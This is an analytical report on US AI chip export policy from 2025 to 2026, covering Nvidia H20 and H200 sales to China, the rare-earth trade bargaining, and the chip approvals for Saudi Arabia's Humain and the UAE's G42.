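They concluded that the United States should sell China chips that its companies prefer to Huawei's, while keeping the best ones back.

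On the 28 May call, Huang argued that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from US competition only strengthens them abroad". He said American policy was based on the assumption that China could not make AI chips, which he called "now clearly wrong". Sacks made the same point about competition in July. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that he wanted to take market share from Huawei and considered the H20 a "deprecated chip", but opposed selling China the best and latest chips.

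The argument about software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Developers have spent years writing and tuning code for it. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to adapt that code, test it again and often accept slower results until its engineers have tuned it. On the same call Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said tuning had made the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, four times as fast at running models over two years. Huang added that "the platform that wins the AI developers wins AI", and that half the world's AI researchers were in China.

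In a television interview on 15 July, reported by Quartz, Lutnick set out a rule for deciding what to sell. He said that China was quite able to make its own chips, so the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build" and sell enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". He said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Lutnick's rule is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected in 2022, except that the limit rises with Chinese progress, so each time Huawei makes a better chip, the United States would have to allow sales of a better one too.

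The argument about research money came up less often, and there was little evidence for it in 2025. China brought Nvidia $17 billion in the financial year to January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue, and Nvidia estimated that the Chinese market for AI processors would be worth nearly $50 billion. But the company was not short of money. In the quarter when it lost the H20 business, it paid its shareholders $14.3 billion in dividends and share buybacks, and it forecast total operating expenses, including research, of about $5.7 billion for the following quarter. The argument may fit a smaller company such as AMD better. Axios also noted that the administration was taking money from the chipmakers by demanding a share of their sales to China, which it set at 15 per cent for the H20.

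### The case against selling

Opponents of the sales start from the shortage of computing power in China.

1. Computing power is scarce and largely decides who leads in AI, and China has less of it than the United States.
2. China will replace American chips as soon as it can, whatever Washington does.
3. In the meantime, American chips fill the gap and let Chinese companies build and run AI that they could not manage with Chinese chips alone.

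They concluded that sales strengthen a rival during the years that matter most and gain only a temporary market in return.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, later argued for the first premise before the Senate. Feith (2026) granted that China had excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a determined government, but thought computing power would probably be decisive. He said Chinese AI chips were falling further behind American ones, largely because of the export controls. If he was right, the controls had not had the effect Huang described, at least by June 2026.

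American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) argued from history that China would replace American chips. In the late 1990s, supporters of trade with China had also promised that American companies would set the standard there if they got in early. According to the think tank, China lets foreign companies in only until it has learned what they know, and then pushes them out. This describes some industries well, including high-speed trains and telecommunications equipment, but Chinese airlines still buy Boeing and Airbus aircraft because China has not managed to make enough good ones of its own. Replacing foreign products can take decades when they are hard to make, and advanced chips are among the hardest.

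CNAS (2025), published on 16 December, argued that selling Nvidia chips to China could reduce America's market share in other countries, which is the opposite of what Krishnan wanted. China had so far kept its own AI chips for use at home. If it could buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, it could export more of its own, and these would compete with American ones.

### What would test the premises

All six premises are factual claims that evidence could in principle settle. Some describe conditions in 2025, and others predict what companies and governments will do. People who agree on every fact could still disagree about how much additional market share is worth a given increase in China's military and economic power, because evidence cannot settle that question.

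The largest factual disagreement is over Huawei's capacity. If Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia chips will not find Huawei ones either, and Nvidia's sales add to China's total without taking business from Huawei. If Huawei has unsold chips, or could expand its factories faster with more orders, each Nvidia sale takes some business from it. Huawei's production, unsold stock and waiting times are better evidence on this question than buyers' preferences, which are weak evidence on their own.

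The claim about software predicts that Chinese developers will go back to Nvidia whenever they have the choice. One could test this by counting the leading Chinese models trained on Huawei chips and checking whether their developers return to CUDA when Nvidia chips become available. Lennart Heim found only two models trained on Huawei chips in January 2025, which gives a starting point for the count. The research premise holds only if a chipmaker's research spending falls when it loses China, or grows more slowly than its competitors'. In May 2025 Nvidia still expected its operating expenses for the year to grow by about 35 per cent.

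Computing power is scarce in China if companies there pay well above the normal price for smuggled chips, rent computing power abroad and delay models for lack of hardware. If the Chinese government intends to replace American chips whatever Washington does, it is likely to discourage its companies from buying them even when Washington allows it.

### The licence requirement for the H20

Nvidia had sold the H20 in China for over a year without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the chip now needed one, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to ABC News' *Nvidia shares fall after it says US controls on exports of AI*, officials were worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Exporters already needed a licence for chips going into Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion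 charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report, quotes one group's opinion that Tencent had very likely broken this rule by installing H20s in a facility that trained a large model. The group also suspected DeepSeek of breaking it.

Nvidia had no time to sell its inventory of H20s, and nobody outside China wanted the chip. In May it wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had first estimated, because it found a use for some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the order arrived and could not deliver another $2.5 billion. Its revenue was still 69 per cent higher than a year earlier. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next quarter. Huang said Nvidia could not weaken the Hopper design any further to comply.

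The administration reversed itself three months later. On 14 July, days after Huang had met Trump, Nvidia announced that it was applying for licences and said the government had assured it that it would get them soon. AMD likewise expected to resume sales of its MI308 chip. A Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025) said Chinese companies were rushing to order H20s, which required getting onto a list that Nvidia had drawn up. Reuters' sources named ByteDance and Tencent among the applicants, though ByteDance denied it.

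Members of Congress from both parties objected. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the decision "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's own position. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of companies like DeepSeek. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies thought the effect would depend on how many chips China got. With a million H20s, he thought, China could greatly narrow the American lead or even overtake the United States.

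A million H20s have about as much computing power as 150,000 H100s, but their memory can deliver data as fast as that of nearly 1.2 million H100s. Kaushik's estimate looks exaggerated on processing speed alone, but memory speed matters for models that reason at length before they answer. Huang had told investors in May that such models need hundreds or thousands of times more tokens per task than earlier ones. When Sacks called the H20 "deprecated" and Lutnick called it "fourth best", they were describing only its processing speed.

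### Chips for magnets

Lutnick also gave a different reason for the reversal. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters. China dominates the supply of rare earths, 17 metals used in phones, electric cars, weapons and the strong magnets in many motors. It had cut off exports in the spring, during a tariff war in which American duties reached 145 per cent and Chinese duties 125 per cent. The two governments then negotiated in Geneva and London. NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) quotes Lutnick as saying that, in the magnets deal, American officials had told the Chinese "we would start to resell them". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the controls a "negotiating chip", according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia and AMD to resume AI Chip sales to China*.

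The bargain covered chip-design software as well as the H20. The Commerce Department restricted sales of the software to China in late May and lifted those restrictions at the beginning of July.

A licence suits this kind of bargaining because the government can grant, limit or revoke it without asking Congress. But the security argument of April is hard to reconcile with the trade argument of July. If the H20 was dangerous in a Chinese supercomputer, a supply of magnets did not reduce the danger. If it was harmless, the government had cost Nvidia billions of dollars to gain something to trade. A defender could answer that American weapons also need rare earths, so officials were weighing one security interest against another. That would be a reasonable defence of the deal, though unrelated to the American stack.

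The mixed motives also make the July decision hard to interpret. The administration may have believed Huang's argument, or it may have needed the magnets and found his argument convenient.

### Beijing turns the chips down

Lutnick's talk of addiction caused offence in China, which had fought Britain over opium in the nineteenth century. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Chinese leaders found it "insulting" and that officials then discouraged companies from ordering H20s.

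On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and suggested that someone could track or disable the chips remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the summons to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. The Action Plan had recommended exploring similar functions eight days earlier. Features that show Washington where a chip is also give Beijing a reason to refuse it, so stricter enforcement conflicts with larger sales to China.

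By mid-September, according to Axios, the Chinese government had told the country's large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Nvidia's sales fell drastically.

| Nvidia's financial quarter | H20 sales |
|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | $4.6 billion before the licence requirement; $2.5 billion more blocked |
| May to July 2025 | None to China; Nvidia had planned for $8 billion |
| August to October 2025 | About $50 million |

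Paoli (2025) reported that Nvidia had no Chinese sales in the quarter to July. This is weak evidence about demand, because Nvidia had no licences for nearly all of that time. The autumn figure is more informative because Nvidia had licences by then. Its Chinese sales were still only about 1 per cent of their spring level. According to the market research firm TrendForce, Kress attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China.

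The result counts against the plan to keep China dependent, at least as Lutnick had described it. A strategy of addiction works only if Chinese companies keep buying, and Beijing stopped them within weeks of hearing about it. American Compass would have predicted this. Krishnan's side could answer that Beijing had accepted his reasoning, since a government that wants Huawei to succeed should block Nvidia's sales if they hurt Huawei. But then the policy fails for a different reason, which is that China can always refuse to buy.

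The H20 case is also awkward for opponents of the sales. If computing power is as scarce and decisive as Feith thinks, the Chinese government was giving up a great deal. Chinese companies had wanted the chips, so the shortage was probably real. Their government may have thought an independent chip industry was worth a few years with less computing power. It may also have been waiting for an offer of something better than the fourth-best chip, or counting on smuggled and rented chips. Nvidia's sales figures are consistent with all of these explanations.

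### The autumn truce

Export controls came back into the trade talks in the autumn. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. This closed an old loophole and affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, covering some foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese material. This approach was similar to the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

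Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a truce. China suspended its new rare-earth controls for a year, and the United States did the same with its new ownership rule. Trump also halved a 20 per cent tariff that he had imposed over fentanyl. In July the administration had traded a licence covering particular chips, whereas the ownership rule was a general measure against evasion, with the same purpose as the enforcement section of the administration's own Action Plan. China had used the same pressure twice in six months, and the United States had loosened an export control both times.

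The truce included no public promise of better AI chips. Nvidia wanted to sell China a version of Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, but Trump said in November that the most advanced chips, including Blackwells, should not go there. In June 2026, Feith still described this as the administration's main policy. That policy did not rule out the H200, which had more than six times the computing power of the H20.

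## Approvals for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in 2025

On 19 November 2025, three weeks after the truce with China, the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's most advanced chip, the GB300, to Humain of Saudi Arabia and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of the chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* predicted that the approvals would "promote continued American AI dominance and global technological leadership".

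That claim is easier to defend for the Gulf than for China. Saudi Arabia is an American partner with no advanced chip industry of its own, so sales there raise America's market share without directly strengthening a rival. The dispute is over who uses the chips after delivery, who controls the data centres, and whether the United States got enough in return.

### Trump's visit in May

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain on 12 May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. The company belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It builds data centres, develops Arabic language models and wants to sell computing power abroad. According to Fortune (2025), it hopes to supply 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which would put it behind only the United States and China.

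On 13 May, NVIDIA (2025) and Humain announced data centres of up to 500 megawatts that would use several hundred thousand chips over five years. The first phase would use 18,000 GB300s. The same day, AMD (2025) and Humain agreed to invest up to $10 billion in another 500 megawatts of capacity. BIS also stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule that day, including its quota for Saudi Arabia.

Trump also secured a Saudi promise to invest $600 billion in the United States. The deals in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) suggest that this total includes more than Saudi investment. Saudi Arabia was to buy nearly $142 billion of American arms, $14.2 billion of gas turbines and other energy equipment, and $4.8 billion of Boeing aircraft. A group of mostly American companies, including Google and Oracle, was to spend another $80 billion across the two countries. For AI, the clearest Saudi investment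 was a plan by the company DataVolt to put $20 billion into American data centres and energy infrastructure. The White House put all Saudi direct investment in the United States at $9.5 billion in 2023, so the kingdom would have to invest far more to keep its promise.

Two days later in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a much larger project, a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus covering ten square miles. G42 would build it and American companies would help run it. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) states that the computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Lennart Heim of RAND calculated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other major AI project announced by then, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025).

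A Reuters report in Malay Mail described a draft agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would get the rest. For every data centre G42 built in the Emirates, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. The negotiators left the security requirements and the definition of an advanced chip to a later working group.

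### The first Emirati licences

No Gulf licences followed for about four months. Just Security had suggested after the visit that officials who opposed the deals might slow down the licences or add conditions. Another reason for the delay was a rule that the Emirates would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received, which officials described in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg report from October. BIS issued the first licences once the Emirates had concrete plans for such investment. They covered several billion dollars' worth of chips, all for American companies such as Oracle and none for G42.

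Microsoft later disclosed that it had received its licences in September, the first for the Emirates under Trump. They covered GB300s with the combined computing power of 60,400 A100s, a much older chip. The Associated Press's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reported this as more than 60,000 chips. The real number is probably between 5,000 and 7,500 GB300 processors, depending on how Microsoft calculated the equivalence.

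Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Semafor that the company had been about to run out of computing power in the Emirates (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025). He hoped that G42 would get its own licences once US officials knew more about its security measures, but would not predict when.

Trump did not seem to be following his government's decisions. In a television interview broadcast on 2 November, the day before Microsoft's announcement, he said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States".

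### The Saudi agreements of November

The crown prince visited Washington on 18 November, his first trip to the United States since 2018, and raised the Saudi pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) listed an AI memorandum alongside agreements on nuclear energy, critical minerals and defence, including future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets. Because chips were one part of a much larger exchange, it is hard to say what Saudi Arabia gave specifically for them. The Saudi announcements contained no dollar-for-dollar rule like the Emirati one.

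The next day Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and the Saudi foreign minister signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025), the partnership covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, training and investment. Saudi Arabia contributes land, energy and a location between several large markets. The governments announced no number of chips or timetable with the partnership, but Commerce gave a number separately in its approvals for Humain and G42.

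These approvals went further than the autumn licences because the Gulf companies could now buy the chips themselves. In May, Lutnick had promised that American companies would operate the Emirati data centres. A few weeks later he told Congress that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American operator ran both the data centre and the cloud service. Commerce did not say in November whether Humain and G42 had to meet this condition.

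### Humain's plans and the approved number

During the crown prince's visit, Humain announced several projects, mainly with Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business AWS, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The figures in the table come from HUMAIN (2025) and, for the joint venture with AMD and the network company Cisco, from AMD (2025). Musk gave the size of the first xAI phase, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

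| Project | Planned size | First phase |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States, over three years | Up to 600,000 chips | Not given |
| Data centres for xAI in Saudi Arabia | Main site of 500 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts, about 18,000 GB300s |
| "AI Zone" in Riyadh, run by AWS | Up to 150,000 chips | Not given |
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 | 100 megawatts |
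| **Approved for Humain** | **Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s** | |

The projects probably overlap, so their sizes should not be added together. The approval covers less than 6 per cent of the 600,000 Nvidia chips alone. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the same ratio as in Heim's estimate for Abu Dhabi. At that ratio, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts. Humain could fill the first phase of the xAI site with some chips left over, but less than a sixth of the main site.

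Comparing the approval with the 600,000 chips understates it slightly, because some of those chips would go to the United States, where they need no export licence. Humain did not say how many. If AWS buys the chips for its Riyadh zone, it will need its own licences.

By the standards of earlier policy, 35,000 GB300s is a large number. They have the computing power of about 88,000 H100s if Commerce was counting single processors, or nearly 180,000 if it was counting modules with two processors each. In the TPP units of the Diffusion Rule, 35,000 processors come to 2.1 billion, more than two and a half times the ordinary Saudi quota for 2025 to 2027. This is a third more than a trusted national company could have held at the end of 2025, but less than half of what such a company could have held in 2027. Humain could eventually have bought this many chips under President Biden's rule as well,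 provided it met the published security conditions.

The Middle East Institute considered the number modest but the precedent more important, because the approval created a legal route for much larger sales, though it did not guarantee them. Looking back in 2026, Leber and colleagues thought Gulf ambitions had peaked in mid-2025, before the approvals.

### What is public about the security conditions

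Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuous monitoring. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials were still working out some details when they announced the sales.

Hawkins reported for Bloomberg, in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, that the agreements with both governments contained terms against diversion to hostile countries. Her sources would not describe the conditions on the chips. Humain had publicly promised not to buy equipment from Huawei, and G42 had promised during the Biden administration to get rid of its Huawei equipment.

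More is known about the Emirates, largely because of Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42. The agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks. The Emirati government also agreed to work with Washington on rules for identifying whoever uses the computing power. Humain had no comparable public agreement in November 2025.

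Several questions that matter for Humain's chips had no public answer:

- whether Chinese companies, or their foreign subsidiaries, may rent them
- whether an American company must operate the data centre
- how often American officials may inspect it, and what Humain has to report
- whether the chips must be able to prove their location
- what Humain loses if it breaks the conditions

The Diffusion Rule had answered most of these questions in public for large national buyers. There is little reason to keep secret a rule about which customers may rent chips, though there can be good reasons to withhold details such as the layout of a data centre's defences. Supporters of the sales also wanted more openness. Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the Middle East Institute's memo, asked Commerce to publish the requirements and set a timetable for delivery so that companies could plan. In a mostly critical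 analysis of the May deals, ChinaTalk had allowed that strong safeguards might justify them once the details were known, but six months later outsiders still could not judge whether they did.

### The case for selling to the Gulf

Sacks argued that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", while Biden's had forced Gulf countries "into China's arms". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the deals would help lock in American technology across the region.

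Soliman also argued that the side with the most computing power will lead in AI, and that the United States has to build with partners abroad to stay ahead of China. The Gulf has the money, land and cheap energy that American data-centre companies need. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, also favoured active partnerships on computing power abroad, but she had serious worries about the Gulf states as partners.

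The strength of the argument about China depends on what China could have sold. Bloomberg found in July that Huawei had offered Emirati customers a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, along with remote access to better systems in China, and got little response. A 910B has roughly the processing power of an A100, so the chips offered were together equal to a few hundred GB300s. Sacks treated Huawei's approach as a reason to hurry. Other administration officials concluded that Huawei could not compete on a large scale, which seems the better reading for 2025. American sales may still have kept Huawei out of later contracts, but Gulf governments had no Chinese supplier for hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so Washington could have asked them for more without much risk that they would buy from China instead.

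Chinese companies continued to do business in the region after the deals. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute said the Emirates had reserved their most important technology partnerships for American companies, but that Chinese companies still had "very compelling offerings" for others.

### Diversion and Chinese access

Members of Congress from both parties worried that the chips would end up helping China. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, and seven colleagues asked for safeguards against resale to China and Russia. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was seeking indirect access to American technology and called for "verifiable guardrails", according to The Cipher Brief. Some administration officials also worried about the Gulf's ties to Beijing.

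Sacks replied that a security agreement and a policy of "trust but verify" would easily solve the problem. He wrote that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". This is a reasonable point about large installations. Nvidia's standard GB300 rack holds 72 processors and weighs more than a tonne, so 35,000 processors would fill fewer than 500 racks, which an inspector could count in a day.

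But verification requires inspectors, and the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, pointed out that BIS had laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million of its budget, after years of reports that it was short of people and money.

Counting racks also does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips over the internet, which American rules largely allowed in 2025. A condition in Humain's licence could have prohibited such rentals. The Emirati promise to check customers addressed this problem directly, and was stronger than Humain's promise about Huawei, which covered only the equipment Humain buys.

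### Frontier AI and surveillance in authoritarian states

Speaking about who might end up leading in AI, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that she "would not want that to be a non-democratic authoritarian regime" (*Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports*). An unnamed Trump administration official had said that the Emirates, not the United States, could have the world's most powerful AI training site by 2029. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected American companies to move work to the Gulf for cheaper energy, lighter regulation and less local opposition.

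Humain's plans support the concern, because its xAI site is meant to train future Grok models as well as run existing ones. This would put the weights of a leading American model on servers in Saudi Arabia. The Diffusion Rule would have barred trusted American companies from placing more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country like Saudi Arabia. The administration had not announced a replacement for that limit.

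Lutnick responded to the objection by promising American management of the data centres. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* that "what we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US". If both promises hold, the Gulf will add to American computing power without replacing it. The November approvals were far too small to move the centre of AI development. The objection applies to the gigawatt plans, which Washington can still decide on licence by licence.

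The number of chips matters less for surveillance, because a government needs far fewer than 35,000 GB300s to search messages or recognise faces in a crowd. Schumer's group wanted human-rights safeguards, and CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* warned that governments could use chips approved for civilian purposes to start military programmes or strengthen authoritarian rule. Microsoft's agreement with G42 at least includes a standard for responsible AI. The public statements on Humain's approval contained no human-rights condition, even though the Biden administration had cited surveillance of citizens as one reason for the controls on China.

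### Leverage and American buyers

*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) compared the deals to America's old dependence on Gulf oil. A host government controls the land, electricity and permits for every data centre on its territory. If American AI companies come to rely on those data centres, the host government can ask for favours in return, and Washington cannot easily bring the chips home.

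The administration expected Saudi Arabia to depend on the United States rather than the reverse. Humain will need new chips every few years, as well as software and repairs, and BIS can refuse the next licence or revoke the current one. The United States clearly has the stronger position when Humain has 70 megawatts of capacity in Riyadh. If that grew to several gigawatts, and companies such as xAI and OpenAI trained their best models there, cutting off supplies would also hurt the American companies using the chips.

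The early negotiations were important because Washington had the most leverage before it approved anything. *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) judged the deals by whether Trump used this leverage to reduce the risks. Evidence from the Emirati talks is not encouraging. American officials at one point planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year, then raised the figure to 500,000. Some officials told Bloomberg that the United States had got too little for the increase, especially on China, and that the security terms in the May agreement were too vague. The dollar-for-dollar rule shows that the administration could bargain hard, at least over investment.

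Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also argued that American companies were short of computing power, so each chip sent to the Gulf left one fewer for them. They saw less risk in limited sales to data centres run by American companies. The effect on American buyers depends on who uses the chips. When Microsoft installs GB300s in Abu Dhabi for its own cloud, or Humain rents them to xAI, an American company still gets the computing power. When Humain keeps them for Arabic models or Saudi customers, American buyers may have to wait longer. The two approvals totalled 70,000 GB300s, spread over licences that normally last four years. At that rate any shortage would be slight, but other buyers would notice the shortage if the Emirates alone received 500,000 a year.

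### The Trump family's business interests

The American Security Project also feared that reported business deals between Gulf leaders and Trump family companies created conflicts of interest that kept officials from fully considering the risks to national security. The best-known deal became public in May 2025, two weeks before Trump's visit. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, would use a digital currency issued by the family's firm World Liberty Financial to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42. In Saudi Arabia, the developer Dar Global pays to use the Trump name on its buildings.

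The White House denies any conflict and says that Trump's assets are in a trust run by his children. The timing does not prove that the money influenced a licence. G42 waited six months after the visit and was approved after Microsoft and Oracle, and the administration had openly stated commercial and strategic reasons for the sales. But the trust does not remove Trump's financial interest, and the President has the final word when departments disagree about a licence. Publishing the security conditions would have let outsiders check whether G42 and Humain faced terms as strict as Microsoft's.

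## The H200 decision and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia ship the H200, a far better chip than the H20, to "approved customers" in China and would receive 25 per cent (Trump 2025, *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*). He wrote that President Xi had "responded positively". He did not say how many chips Nvidia could ship or what the government would get 25 per cent of.

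Most of Trump's reasons concerned American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. He also complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, though Chinese companies had bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s. Officials considered the decision a compromise, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. They would keep Blackwell chips and their successors, Rubin, out of China, but they believed that selling China no AI chips would help Huawei.

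Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, seems to have had a large part in the decision. In December 2026, two House committees questioned the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, for more than nine hours. Teter told them that Huang had driven the push to sell H200s in China, according to a report based on the transcript, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026).

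### What became eligible and what did not

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule five weeks later. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS head Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". By contrast, Jake Sullivan's 2022 policy had called for a limit that stayed fixed as chips improved.

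The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS will now consider chips for China case by case if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have fitted these ceilings to AMD's MI325X, which falls just below both. The H200 is well below both, while one processor of a GB300 has nearly three times the permitted TPP. The ceilings do not rise automatically, so BIS would have to issue another rule to make chips above them eligible for the same review.

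The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore cannot use the new policy for another chip designed for China, like the A800 or the H20.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for:

- more powerful chips for any buyer in China
- shipments to China from a third country, and transfers between companies inside China, even of H200s
- sales to other countries under a US arms embargo
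- sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere in the world

ByteDance can apply to install H200s in Shanghai, but under the last restriction its Singapore subsidiary should expect a refusal for the same chips, even though American officials could probably inspect a data centre in Singapore more easily. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains the restriction as a way to stop Chinese companies from evading the rules by ordering through subsidiaries.

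The restriction on third countries matters because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia can expect to be refused a licence to ship the chips directly from Taiwan to China, but it may get one if it brings them to the United States first. This allows the chips to be tested in the United States and lets the government collect its 25 per cent there.

### American supply and the 50 per cent cap

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must make nine certifications. Three of them protect American buyers. The exporter reports how many of the chips it has shipped to customers in the United States. It promises not to fill a Chinese order if that would delay an American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It certifies that the Chinese order will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for American users.

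Nvidia may find its promise about factory capacity hard to keep. In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) argues that TSMC is so short of capacity that making more H200s displaces other chips, and that Nvidia's Blackwell customers may have to wait longer or pay more. BIS can examine order books and production plans at any time, including after delivery, but these don't show what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order, which is what the certification is about. BIS would have a clear case only if an American customer's chips arrived late.

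The exporter must also show that combined shipments to China and Macau will stay within a cap. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the cap as half the number of products shipped to customers in the United States. The regulation itself measures the cap in aggregate total processing performance (TPP) and counts shipments to US customers from the chip's commercial launch until the date of the application.

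Suppose Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to American customers. Their aggregate TPP is 1,000,000 × 15,832, or about 15.8 billion. Half of that is about 7.9 billion, the TPP of 500,000 H200s. Counting products gives the same answer, because every H200 has the same TPP.

The two versions differ only if an exporter may pool different chips. Suppose Nvidia has also shipped a million A100s in the United States, with a TPP of 4,992 each, and wants to send China only H200s.

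| Reading of the cap | H200s allowed |
|---|---|
| Half of American H200 shipments | 500,000 |
| Half of the pooled TPP of both chips | About 658,000 |
| Half of the pooled number of both chips | 1,000,000 |

The first reading best fits the regulation, which compares exports with American shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities". But lawyers described the cap differently. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* summarises it in words that would allow pooling. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) applies it to the chips exported under a given licence. If every licence had its own cap, two licences could together allow as many H200s to go to China as American customers had ever bought. The regulation's wording seems to cover all exports of the chip to China and Macau, and separate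 caps would do little to limit the total.

BIS can check this condition fairly well without sending anyone to China, even after delivery, by comparing licences and customs records with the exporter's accounts. But the cap applies to each model separately, so AMD has its own allowance for the MI325X, and smuggled chips do not count towards any allowance. Each new American sale of an H200 also raises the limit, though such sales should slow as American customers move to Blackwell.

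### Screening customers and remote users

Five certifications concern the people who will own or use the chips. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes and that nobody involved in the sale is on the Entity List or certain sanctions lists. The buyer must not give these excluded parties remote access to the chips. The exporter must also describe how the buyer screens its own customers and physically protects the chips.

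BIS can check names against its lists before it grants a licence, and an inspector could later check that the chips and the guards are where they should be. Finding out what the chips are used for is much harder. A military research institute could rent them through a civilian company, or a civilian company could do the institute's work. An inspector counting racks would not see either arrangement, and the best evidence would be in the buyer's own records.

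If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list any intended remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with a parent company there. For a large Chinese cloud company, that could mean listing thousands of ordinary domestic customers, who will change many times during a four-year licence. BIS can check the listed names, but it has no obvious way to find users the exporter left out. Morgan Lewis thought the condition departed significantly from BIS's long-standing view that renting out computing power is not in itself an export.

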